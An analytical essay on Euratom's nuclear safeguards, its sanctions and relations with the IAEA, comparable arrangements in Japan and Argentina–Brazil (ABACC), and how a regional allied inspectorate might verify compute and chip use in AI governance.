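Euratom can punish an operator directly, and the IAEA cannot. Mildenstein lists eight sanctions between 1990 and 2006 and describes a ninth case, from 2021:

| Year | Operator | Country | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels | West Germany | Outside administration |
| 1992 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Dounreay | Britain | Warning |
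| 1994 | Escuela Técnica Superior | Spain | Warning |
| 1994 | ATUE, Cadarache | France | Warning |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | Britain | Warning |
| 1997 | Enusa, Juzbado | Spain | Warning |
| 2005 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Harwell | Britain | Warning |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group, Sellafield | Britain | Warning |
| 2021 | Campus Tecnológico e Nuclear | Portugal | Warning |

Advanced Nuclear Fuels challenged its punishment in the European Court of Justice. In 1993, the Court recognised the Commission's power to act against past infringements as well as continuing ones. Without this power, an operator could escape a penalty by correcting its records once inspectors had found the fault.

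Some of the warnings concerned basic bookkeeping. At Dounreay, a nuclear research site in Scotland, inspectors found faults in how the operator recorded transfers, took stock and measured material. The operator did not dispute the accounting failures, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992*. At Sellafield, in north-west England, a series of inspections found accounts and reports that did not fully meet Euratom's standards. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Commission set deadlines for correcting this.

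Five of the nine cases were in Britain and France. The IAEA had only limited access there because both have nuclear weapons, so Euratom's willingness to criticise their civil operators was particularly useful. It also suggests that a group of allies will not always protect its most powerful members.

The Commission has imposed only nine sanctions in more than thirty years, and eight were warnings. It has never used the most severe penalty available, which is to take away an operator's nuclear material. Operators may generally have behaved well, or the Commission may have preferred to settle problems quietly. The second explanation is plausible because the Commission did not publish its warnings to Cadarache and Harwell. Unpublished warnings may persuade operators to improve, but they do not show other governments that Euratom is enforcing its rules.

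### The discovery in Portugal

The 2021 case began when IAEA inspectors used complementary access in a Euratom country and found undeclared nuclear material. Mildenstein does not name the country, but she cites the Commission's decision of 10 June 2021, which concerns the Campus Tecnológico e Nuclear, a research centre in Portugal. The operator had reported the material as used up, discarded into the environment or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, in inadequate storage.

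The accounts would not have exposed the mistake. Suppose a laboratory has 3 kilograms of uranium, writes off all of it as waste and leaves it in a storeroom that nobody checks. (The Commission has not published the real quantity.)

Book inventory: 3 − 3 = 0 kg

Material unaccounted for: 0 − 0 = 0 kg

If inspectors accept the waste entry and check only the places where the laboratory says it keeps uranium, they will find nothing wrong. To detect a false entry, they would have to look in the storeroom or ask for proof that the uranium became waste.

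The IAEA took no enforcement action against Portugal, but the European Commission, using the IAEA's information, issued a warning to the research centre. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* lists two infringements. The centre had not given the Commission a correct and complete description of its installation on time, and it had no reliable system for reporting all its nuclear material. The Commission told it to correct the faults as soon as possible and to report within three months on what it had done.

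Mildenstein presents the case as an example of the two systems complementing each other, since the IAEA could look beyond the declared material and Euratom could discipline the operator. The published decision does not mention the IAEA, so the evidence for its part in the discovery is her account. As a Commission legal officer, she had no obvious reason to falsely credit the IAEA with finding the problem.

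The case is also less flattering to Euratom than she suggests. Its inspectors had not found the material, even though its treaty gives them access to all places they need to see. The IAEA would probably have missed it too if it had only watched Euratom's inspectors or repeated some of their measurements. The IAEA was useful because it looked somewhere else. This is a reason to judge outside inspection more by the inspectors' powers and methods than by the number of days they spend in the plants.

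Mildenstein does not regard this as a case of diversion, and nothing suggests that the centre meant to deceive anyone. One case of poor record-keeping cannot show how well the system would deal with a government determined to hide a weapons programme. But it is evidence that the IAEA can use the Additional Protocol to uncover something in a Euratom country that Euratom has overlooked.

### Britain leaves

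On 29 March 2017 the British government gave notice that it would leave Euratom as well as the European Union. Euratom is legally separate from the EU, and the 2016 referendum question had not mentioned it. In *BREXATOM*, Sudakovova (2019) cites Silke Goldberg, a specialist in European nuclear law, who thought the decision to leave Euratom was mainly political and that the government did not want to remain under the jurisdiction of a foreign institution.

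Britain had relied on Euratom to inspect its civil nuclear installations and collect descriptions of them. Euratom carried out some of these inspections jointly with the IAEA, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*. Britain now had to create its own system for tracking nuclear material and give its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), more safeguards inspectors. Because Euratom was a party to Britain's existing agreement with the IAEA, Britain also needed a new one, as well as new agreements with the countries that supplied it with nuclear goods.

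The equipment in British plants was also an issue because Euratom owned some of it. Under the draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018, Britain would take over Euratom's equipment at the end of a transition period and reimburse the EU. Britain also undertook to run a system with "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's.

The government had planned to run its new computer system alongside Euratom's from the end of 2018 and take over in March 2019. Britain left Euratom on 31 January 2020, and the transition lasted until the end of that year, which gave the government 21 months more than it had planned. ONR now inspects under British regulations made in 2019, known as NSR19. Its inspectors carried out 26 inspections at nuclear sites in the period covered by ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2024*, some of them to check operators' accounts. They also stay in regular contact with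 operators and assess the documents they submit.

This number is not enough to judge whether the British system is as effective as Euratom's, because an inspection can last a few hours or several days, and well-run sites need fewer of them. The clearer change is that the inspectors now work for a British public body, ONR, whereas Euratom's came from several countries and answered to the Commission. The IAEA still provides outside checks, but only at plants it selects from those Britain offers. Because Britain already has nuclear weapons, the change has little effect on the risk that they will spread. A state without nuclear weapons would give its neighbours more cause for concern if it replaced Euratom's inspectors with its own.

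### The 2025 rules and the inspectors' new software

A Commission evaluation in 2022 found that Euratom's 2005 safeguards regulation had worked but was becoming less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, the Council approved it in February 2025, and it came into force on 6 July 2025 as Regulation 2025/974.

The new regulation reduces the paperwork for users of small amounts of nuclear material. For some complex plants, it requires designers to consider safeguards from the beginning, so that inspectors do not have to fit cameras and measuring points into a finished building. The European Commission (2025) also introduced forms for new kinds of installation, such as novel reactors and underground stores for spent fuel. Inspectors cannot easily measure spent fuel once it is buried, so they need reliable records from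 before the burial.

The regulation requires operators to submit more of their reports electronically. It also includes a form for the general description of a nuclear site, the kind of information the IAEA needs under the Additional Protocol. It keeps special procedures for France, where some civil plants and materials may also be used to produce weapons. The Commission plans to review the regulation within ten years.

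Euratom's inspectors have also begun using artificial intelligence to review surveillance recordings. The EU has around 100 nuclear power plants, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), and inspectors in Luxembourg have to examine thousands of hours of video from these and other installations. The centre has developed software that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. In its example, the software cut the number of events that inspectors had to review over six months from 700 to 11.

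That is a reduction of about 98 per cent, and the centre says the software still finds everything that matters. Judging that claim would require figures for missed events, which the centre does not give. An inspector can quickly dismiss a false alarm among the 11 events, but will not normally look at the 689 that the software discarded.

The software could also affect the IAEA's independence. Under the New Partnership Approach, officials from both organisations reviewed recordings together. If the IAEA relied on software that Euratom's inspectors had trained, Euratom would in effect choose which parts of the recording the IAEA saw. The IAEA could guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the events the software discarded, or by running separate software on the original recording.

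## 1977–2026: Japan, Argentina and Brazil seek similar terms

In 1958 Sterling Cole predicted that other countries would claim whatever the United States gave Euratom. Japan obtained terms like Euratom's in 1977, and Argentina and Brazil did so in 1991. Euratom had already accepted IAEA inspectors in its plants, so the three countries could claim only the terms of the 1973 agreement, under which the IAEA shared the work with Euratom and limited its own inspections.

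### Japan's national system

Japan had argued for light inspection when governments negotiated the IAEA's model agreement, and it ratified the NPT only in June 1976, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC). It signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 4 March 1977, eleven days after Euratom's came into force, and the agreement took effect that December. The main text is in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977 Between Japan* (1978), known as INFCIRC/255.

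Japan's demand for equality appears in Article 2 of the protocol to the *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, reproduced by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA must treat Japan no less favourably than "other States or a group of States", and the group was plainly Euratom. In return, Japan's inspection system must match theirs in technical effectiveness and "functional independence".

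Concessions to Euratom could spread to Japan more easily than stricter terms could. For example, if the IAEA cut its visits to a certain type of fuel factory in the Euratom countries from twelve a year to six, Japan could ask for six at a similar factory, provided its own inspectors were as good as Euratom's. But if the IAEA decided that the European factories needed eighteen visits, Article 2 would not help it raise the number in Japan.

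The rest of the protocol gave Japan most of what Euratom had won. IAEA inspectors work at the same time as Japan's and only observe them when that is enough, with the same exceptions as in the Euratom countries. Japan also draws up the general schedule in cooperation with the IAEA, and the agreed estimates of inspection work are maximums under normal conditions.

These limits came with conditions. Article 3 of the main agreement requires Japan's national system to verify nuclear material independently, not just collect companies' reports. The limits also depend on Japan's inspectors achieving their "technical objective" at each plant. If they spent 200 days at a plant but a faulty detector prevented them from measuring its plutonium, the IAEA would no longer have to stay within its maximum.

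Even a very good national inspectorate is harder for the IAEA to rely on than a multinational one, because its inspectors work for the government that the IAEA is supposed to check. A Japanese ministry can easily be functionally independent of a private electricity company, but its inspectors cannot be separate from the Japanese state in the way that Euratom's Italian or Dutch inspectors were from West Germany.

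In the earlier example of a store with false plutonium containers, Japan's inspectors would probably expose the fraud if a company were responsible. If the government had ordered it, the IAEA could not rely on their measurements, and its own smaller sample would have only about an even chance of including a false container.

Japan's agreement, like Euratom's, requires the IAEA to make "independent measurements and observations", so the IAEA did not have to accept Japan's figures. But the IAEA agreed to nearly the same limits on its inspections for a single government as it had for a group of governments with reasons to watch one another. The argument for this was the technical quality of Japan's inspections, which is a good reason to trust them to catch a dishonest company but little reason to trust them to expose a dishonest government.

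### Two rivals inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil at first had no trusted inspectorate of their own. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge explain that each suspected the other's nuclear programme was not entirely peaceful. Neither country belonged to the NPT, and both had built enrichment plants that the IAEA could not inspect. After they returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites.

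Nuclear Engineering International lists the formal steps Argentina and Brazil took. In November 1990 the two governments created a common system of nuclear accounts, began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA. In July 1991 they agreed not to test, make or acquire any nuclear explosive and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the common system.

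According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the organisation divides its posts evenly between Argentina and Brazil. Each country nominates two of the four members of the governing commission and supplies six of the twelve members of the secretariat. The two most senior officials, one from each country, exchange posts every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. Each inspects plants in the other country.

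Cross-inspection answers the main objection to a national inspectorate, since an Argentine engineer has no obvious reason to help Brazil hide a bomb. But an Argentine team that reports a small fault in Brazil may expect the Brazilians to be equally strict in return, so both sides could find it convenient to overlook minor problems. There is no evidence that they have done so, but this incentive, which would be weaker in a larger group, is one reason for having a third party present.

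In 2024 ABACC had 75 facilities to verify, including five for enriching uranium. It carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 further visits to check that facilities matched their declared designs. It used 55 of the 100 inspectors on its list. According to ABACC, inspections rose to 119 in 2025.

ABACC's inspections in 2024 took 543 inspector-days. Of these, 387 were in Brazil, partly because the transfer of spent fuel from the Angra 2 reactor to dry storage kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. The total is less than half of the roughly 1,200 days a year that the IAEA alone spent in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states after the 1992 reform. ABACC shows that a small regional inspectorate is practical, but it has not had to inspect a nuclear industry as large as Euratom's.

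### The four-party agreement

In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. It came into force on 4 March 1994. The text, INFCIRC/435, is in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991).

ABACC's arrangement with the IAEA clearly draws on Euratom's. The IAEA verifies the findings of the common system, makes independent measurements, takes "due account" of the system's technical effectiveness and avoids unnecessary duplication. ABACC collects reports that the two governments base on operators' records, keeps the central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly lists of changes. A liaison committee meets at least once a year. An equal-treatment clause like Japan's entitles ABACC to terms no worse than those of comparable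 "regional systems of verification".

But the negotiators left out the rule that IAEA inspectors should observe whenever possible. The Protocol begins with the need for each organisation "to reach its own independent conclusions", and calls for joint work where feasible. Both organisations draw their samples from the same randomly selected items, and the IAEA can take samples when ABACC does not need any. Unlike Japan's protocol, this one does not describe the agreed estimates of inspection work as maximums. By late 1991 Euratom and the IAEA were already looking to replace observation, which had proved wasteful. The four parties may have learned from that experience, although the text does not give their reasons.

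The agreement did not depend on the NPT, which Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In an exchange of letters that took effect in March 1997, the IAEA (1997) and Argentina confirmed that the four-party agreement also met Argentina's obligations under the NPT. The agreement would apply for as long as Argentina remained a party to the NPT, the Latin American treaty or the bilateral accord with Brazil, so ending the bilateral accord alone would not release Argentina from IAEA safeguards.

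### Centrifuges and submarine fuel

The most serious dispute over access was between the IAEA and Brazil, over a new enrichment plant at Resende. In 2004 Brazil kept the plant's centrifuges behind panels, arguing that inspectors who saw them could learn design secrets. The IAEA wanted a better view. Later that year the two sides agreed that the centrifuges would stay hidden but inspectors could examine the pipes and connections around them.

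The pipes matter because an operator might reconnect the machines in a different order to produce highly enriched uranium. Measuring the uranium that enters and leaves the plant would not by itself rule this out. An inspection by ABACC could not have been enough either, because the IAEA has to reach its own conclusion. Brazil's position had some support in the text, which requires the IAEA to take account of the need to "preserve technological secrets".

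Another open question is how safeguards will apply to the nuclear-powered submarine that Brazil is developing. Article 13 of the four-party agreement provides for "special procedures" while nuclear material is fueling the submarine. The conditions are much like those for a submarine under the Euratom agreement, so the IAEA would learn the total amount of fuel but could not claim a right to approve the submarine.

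Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussing these procedures (IAEA, 2024). At the 2026 NPT review conference, Brazil said that the submarine would carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. It had consulted regularly with both agencies since 2022, and senior officials from both had visited the relevant facilities. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, welcomed this cooperation. Australia also plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

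Brazil's choice of low-enriched fuel reduces the risk, but the term covers everything below 20 per cent. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4 per cent counts as only 1.6 effective kilograms, but a tonne near the top of the range counts for far more:

1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19 per cent: 1,000 × 0.19² = 36.1 effective kg

ABACC has a smaller formal role here than in ordinary inspections. Brazil must notify the IAEA through ABACC, but the arrangement is between Brazil and the IAEA. Argentina, the neighbour with the most obvious interest in where the fuel goes, therefore has no formal veto over the arrangement.

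### Three kinds of inspectorate

| | Euratom | Japan | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects whom | Officials from several countries inspect plants across the Community | Japanese officials inspect Japanese plants | Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones |
| Legal powers | Binding rules for companies, access to a court, and sanctions | National law, including sanctions | Inspections and legal action |
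| Relations among members | Allies, several of them wary of West Germany | A single state | Former rivals |
| The IAEA's own checking | Independent measurements, but observation where enough until 1992 | Independent measurements, but observation where enough | Independent measurements, with no preference for observation |

The inspectorate with the most natural independence does not have the strongest legal powers. According to the preamble to the 1973 agreement, in the IAEA's French text, Euratom's members have given its institutions legislative, executive and judicial powers that can take direct effect in national law. NTI lists legal action among ABACC's functions, but no power like Euratom's to put a company under outside administration. Japan's government has ample power over its companies but no reason to use it against itself.

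ABACC's advantage is that its members are rivals. An inspectorate can manage with modest legal powers if each government expects its rival to complain when it refuses access. Japan's system has no such rival, so the IAEA has to provide all the outside scrutiny. Japan's protocol nonetheless leans more towards observation than ABACC's does, probably because Japan copied the terms Euratom had in 1977, before anyone had tested them.

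Ozga argues that Euratom could address its members' concerns about one another, but not those of outside governments, which had no access to its operations. Chile or the United States would have the same difficulty with ABACC if Argentina and Brazil ever decided to cover for each other. With only two members, ABACC would also make such an agreement easier to reach than Euratom would.

### How far the privilege spread

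Cole correctly predicted in 1958 that others would cite Euratom. But the privilege he objected to was freedom from IAEA inspection, which neither Japan nor ABACC obtained, and which Euratom's own non-nuclear-weapon states had given up by 1977. ABACC, the "Latinatom" he had predicted, was formed in 1991 with Argentina and Brazil as its two members, and it helped to bring the IAEA into plants that had been closed to it. The realistic alternative for both countries was probably continued partial inspection, so the Euratom model extended the IAEA's reach there.

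The IAEA's loss is clearer with the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists Brazil as having no Additional Protocol. *Hiroshima Report 2018(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (Hiroshima for Peace, 2018) lists Japan and several Euratom members among the countries that consider the protocol an integral part of safeguards, while Brazil held that it should be voluntary.

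Brazil's regional inspectorate has helped it maintain that position. Since June 2011, according to a text on Brazilian policy in the Cyber Policy Portal's database, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, has recognised the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to an Additional Protocol. The two still differ technically, because the four-party agreement gives the IAEA no routine right to enter a building where nobody has declared nuclear material. The IAEA used that kind of access to find the forgotten material in Portugal. ABACC collected 56 environmental samples in 2024, which might reveal undeclared enrichment, but only at the places it visits. To enter an undeclared building in Brazil, the IAEA would have to ask for a special inspection, which it has rarely done anywhere.

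## 2023–2026: Regional self-verification as a model for allied AI governance

In 2023 academics, companies and political leaders began calling for an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) modelled on the IAEA. They feared that the most capable AI systems could help people make weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape human control. Most of the leading developers are American, so governments that want to check them face a problem like Euratom's. A group of allies could inspect its own developers, but its rivals might not believe the results.

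Each AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model works well. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in data centres. Developers measure this computation in operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear safeguards

The first calls for an "IAEA for AI" contained little detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a more detailed plan, in which an International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether developers followed them, and spread the benefits of the technology. Under a separate agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulations. The United States and its allies would also carry out the largest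 training runs together, in closely guarded facilities.

Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Agreements with adversaries come in the last phase of his joint project. The United States followed a similar order in 1958, when it started a joint reactor programme with Euratom, accepted Euratom's inspections and left the IAEA's role for later.

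*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Robinson that would start with rivals rather than allies. The United States and China would begin negotiating a United Nations agency immediately and set it up by 2028. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of this literature, finds that most analyses of the IAEA as a model also stress the differences between nuclear technology and AI.

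Two further studies deal with methods more than institutions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the IAEA's distinction between correct declarations and complete ones. An inspector of AI would have to establish that developers had used their declared chips as they said, and that nobody had a large hidden stock of chips. The study describes six "layers" of evidence:

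- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's use of electricity;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Governments could begin using the last three fairly soon. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

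In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools the IAEA uses. She rated a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rated voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible. An itemised list of all the hardware in a data centre, the counterpart of a nuclear plant's inventory, received a low rating because no organisation has the power to demand one.

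That low rating supports the case for a regional inspectorate, because the obstacle Krawec identifies is institutional, and a group of allies could remove it on their own territory without waiting for a world agency.

None of these proposals uses Euratom as its model, and no published proposal appears to do so. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the European Union to lead a new organisation, but one that is international rather than regional. Any comparison with Euratom therefore has to start from a hypothetical arrangement.

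### How an allied inspectorate might work

Suppose a group of allied countries agrees that no company may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it declares the training run and the model passes certain safety tests. (According to Belfield, 10²⁶ had emerged by 2024 as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny.) The allies set up a joint inspectorate with staff from every member. Its inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and compare the operators' logs with their declarations. They also visit developers, where they could interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. An outside body, filling the IAEA's role, attends some inspections and rechecks a share of the work.

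The inspectors could keep accounts much like those of a nuclear plant. For example, a data centre's chips might be able to perform at most 60 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. The operator declares 20 × 10²⁵ for training a model and 30 × 10²⁵ for answering customers' requests.

Operations unaccounted for: 60 − 20 − 30 = 10 (× 10²⁵)

The missing 10²⁶ operations would be enough for a secret training run at the limit. They may also have an innocent explanation, such as idle chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out another: chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a company counts as 10 may really have used 15. If that happened here, the declared 20 would have used 30:

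60 − 30 − 30 = 0

A dishonest operator could also cite repeated calculations to hide a secret run. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read the training code or rerun part of it on computers they trusted.

The outside body could do its share by rerunning a random sample of the work. If an operator had falsified 2 per cent of 10,000 logged segments, and rerunning a false segment always exposed it, testing 150 segments would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The test would take about 1.5 per cent of the original computing. As with Fischer's thin layer of samples, this works only if neither the operator nor the allied inspectorate can influence which segments the outside body tests.

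Cryptography could help here. Before the outside body chose which records to check, the operator would give it a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of every record. Any change to a record changes its hash, so the operator could not substitute cleaner records after the outside body had picked hashes at random. Baker and colleagues discuss sampling by hash as a way to reduce the sensitive data operators must store, but they caution that operators might manipulate a sample if they learned the choices while the work was under way. Hashes also cannot reveal a record that the operator never listed, just as random sampling cannot find a container of plutonium that is missing from the inventory.

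Repeated runs have their own form of measurement error, because chips round off numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result slightly. Requiring an exact match would lead inspectors to accuse honest operators, but allowing a wide margin would make cheating easier to hide. For models that are answering requests, Baker and colleagues propose remedies such as recording the random choices and using whole-number arithmetic.

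### Counting chips and copying models

Nuclear safeguards depend on material that inspectors can count or weigh. The best AI counterpart is the chip. Baker and colleagues find chips relatively specialised and bulky compared with the other resources that developers need. Training data and algorithms take up very little space, and water has many other uses. Chips also have few makers. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59.

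A chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium, because it is the machine that makes the sensitive product, the trained model. Accountancy cannot track the model, because someone can copy its weights without removing the original. When a Belgian plant sends 10 kilograms of plutonium to West Germany, by contrast, Belgium has 10 kilograms less, so a false entry leaves a discrepancy in the accounts.

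Copies are also small. In one of their calculations, Baker and colleagues use a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, and a 2-terabyte drive that cost about $90:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

2,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 14 copies on one drive

The leading models may be much larger, but a thief could still carry one in a bag or send it over a network. An allied inspectorate could check how well a developer protected its weights, but it could not use a year-end inventory to establish that no copy had left.

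AI also has no natural equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. The amount that a bomb requires hardly changes, while the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls as developers improve their methods. If that number halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer would no longer have to declare it. Belfield explains that governments use operations as a proxy for ability because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that AI capabilities lack an equivalent of what the IAEA measures, and that proposals which ignore this "transfer the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

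The criticism is fair, though it applies more to claims about safety than about training. Keeping account of chips could give good evidence that nobody had carried out a very large undeclared training run in a known data centre, but it could not show that a declared model was harmless. Evidence for that would depend on the quality of the tests.

A secret data centre would be the AI equivalent of Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, and a site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. Wasil and colleagues list ways to make detection harder, such as building underground, splitting the work between smaller sites or using older chips. The allies' intelligence services could look for such sites abroad. Inside the bloc, the outside body would need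 the right to enter undeclared buildings, a right the IAEA gained on Euratom countries' nuclear sites only in 2004.

### Inspectors, courts and trade secrets

Euratom's inspectors were independent of the government they inspected because they came from several countries, some of them wary of West Germany. An allied AI inspectorate could copy this by sending, say, British, Japanese and Dutch officials into American data centres. These officials would have reason to be strict, since an American company's accident could harm their countries too, but they might also be lenient because their governments depend on the United States for advanced chips and much else. Euratom imposed five of its nine sanctions on operators in its two nuclear-armed members, which offers some reassurance.

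The national institutes that test AI models today are more like Japan's nuclear inspectorate than Euratom's. They may be independent of the companies, but they belong to the state, so they would be unreliable sources of evidence against their own governments. Cross-inspection, as Argentina and Brazil practise it through ABACC, would address this problem better than joint testing by institutes that each report to their own ministers.

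Euratom's legal powers would be harder to reproduce. Its regulations bind companies directly, and the President of its court must decide within three days whether to order a disputed inspection. The United States, Japan and Britain share no court that could do this. Each would probably have to pass a law giving foreign inspectors access to private data centres, and a later legislature could repeal it. Euratom's members were less free to change their minds because its inspections were part of a larger European bargain.

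Possible sanctions are easier to find. Euratom can take away an operator's nuclear material, and an AI inspectorate could stop deliveries of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would have operators switch off hardware whenever inspectors could not get enough assurance about its use. When the evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for an explanation first, then investigate one site more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases. This seems wise, because a body whose only sanction was closing a data centre would rarely dare to use it, and Euratom has never imposed its own heaviest penalty.

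Trade secrets would cause more trouble for AI inspections than they did in the nuclear industry. A nuclear inspector can measure the plutonium that enters and leaves a process without seeing the process, but an AI inspector needs to examine weights, code and data that are trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concern about proprietary information.

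Baker and colleagues propose having computers check sensitive files on the inspectors' behalf. Both sides would examine a small group of computers and secure it against tampering. The developer would load the files, the computers would run the agreed test, and the inspectors would receive as little as a yes or a no. If it worked, this would protect companies better than the 1973 agreement did. But nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies, and inspectors could rely on the result only as far as they trusted that nobody had altered the computers.

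### Leverage and the exempt member

Outsiders twice had leverage over Euratom's inspections. In 1958 the United States could have withheld enriched uranium, but it chose to give way. In 1967 the Soviet Union could withhold its agreement to the NPT, and it used that leverage to insist on a role for the IAEA.

Belfield's plan relies on advanced chips, which could take the place of enriched uranium. Washington already uses them against China, its main rival. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on China days before the two presidents met in November 2026, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the threats to the two countries' détente.

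The Euratom model is hard to apply to AI because the country with the most leverage is also the one whose companies most need inspecting. In 1958 Euratom's fuel supplier, the United States, was not a member and could set conditions for it, at least in principle. In an allied AI bloc, the United States would be both the supplier and the largest member. Its partners have some influence, since advanced chip factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML, but they would probably hesitate to threaten the country that guarantees their security. China could press successfully for outside inspection, as the Soviet Union did with Euratom, only if the United States wanted something from it, such as limits on Chinese AI training, badly enough to accept inspectors in return.

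The United States would probably also want the exemption that France had, since no nuclear power is likely to open its military computing to foreign officials. When France kept Euratom out of Marcoule, inspectors could still check the records of civil plants that sent material there. The line between civil and military use would be much harder to monitor for AI, because a company can give an army a copy of its model while selling the same model to the public.

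A partial remedy would be to exempt chips instead of models. A government could tell the outside body how many chips it had withdrawn for military use and promise to keep the total below a ceiling. The 1973 agreement treats submarine fuel somewhat similarly, since the IAEA learns the total quantity but no military secrets. The ceiling would have to be low enough to prevent a very large training run on the exempt chips, and a government that wanted such a run would not accept that limit.

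### Why allies might begin alone

Allies can start inspecting one another before their rivals agree to take part. Euratom had adopted its rules on declarations and records by 1960, two years before the IAEA's first inspection and eight years before the NPT. Baker (2023) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. He recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with legal powers that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the will.

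A system that begins among allies is also less exposed to quarrels with rivals. Russia had no power over Euratom's inspectors, but it could halt the inspections that it and the United States made of each other's nuclear forces under the START treaties. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia did so in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

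However, an early start can become a lasting privilege. The six members already had a working inspectorate when the NPT negotiations began, and they used it as a reason to keep the IAEA at a distance. Euratom had promised in the 1958 agreement to consult about handing the work over, but it never began the consultations. An AI agreement could guard against this with a guillotine clause, under which outside rechecking would begin on a fixed date whether or not the allies had settled the details. Euratom's members strongly opposed such a clause, which suggests that they expected it to work.

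A joint inspectorate would also have the advantage of experience, since it would learn where operators' logs go wrong, how long a visit takes and which instruments fail. An outside body could learn much of this from it, as the IAEA and Euratom learned from each other when they began sharing laboratories and equipment in 1992. Less of this knowledge would help against a government whose inspectors helped it lie.

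Companies might also accept inspectors from allied countries sooner than Chinese or Russian ones, because their secrets would stay within the bloc. West German industry had the same preference. Competition between allies weakens this argument, since a French AI company could profit from an American rival's code as easily as a Chinese company could. If the sealed computers that Baker and colleagues describe work, they would protect secrets from allied and outside inspectors alike, so there would be less reason to keep outsiders away.

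### What rivals would see

Chinese officials would view an allied inspectorate much as Soviet officials viewed Euratom, because military partners would be certifying one another's good conduct and China could not check the findings. The allies could respond by letting an outside body recheck the work, as in the 1973 agreement. That would help only if the body chose its own samples, did enough of its own tests, and told other governments more than the IAEA did. The Soviet Union, for example, never had a right to know how many containers IAEA inspectors measured in a West German factory.

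Other countries would also ask for the same terms, as Sterling Cole predicted in 1958. China might form an inspectorate with its own partners. When Japan, Argentina and Brazil copied Euratom's arrangement, they admitted IAEA inspectors because the arrangement already included the IAEA. No such outside body exists for AI, so for now a second bloc could copy only the self-inspection. Allies who wanted other blocs to accept outside inspection would have to accept it themselves before others imitated them.

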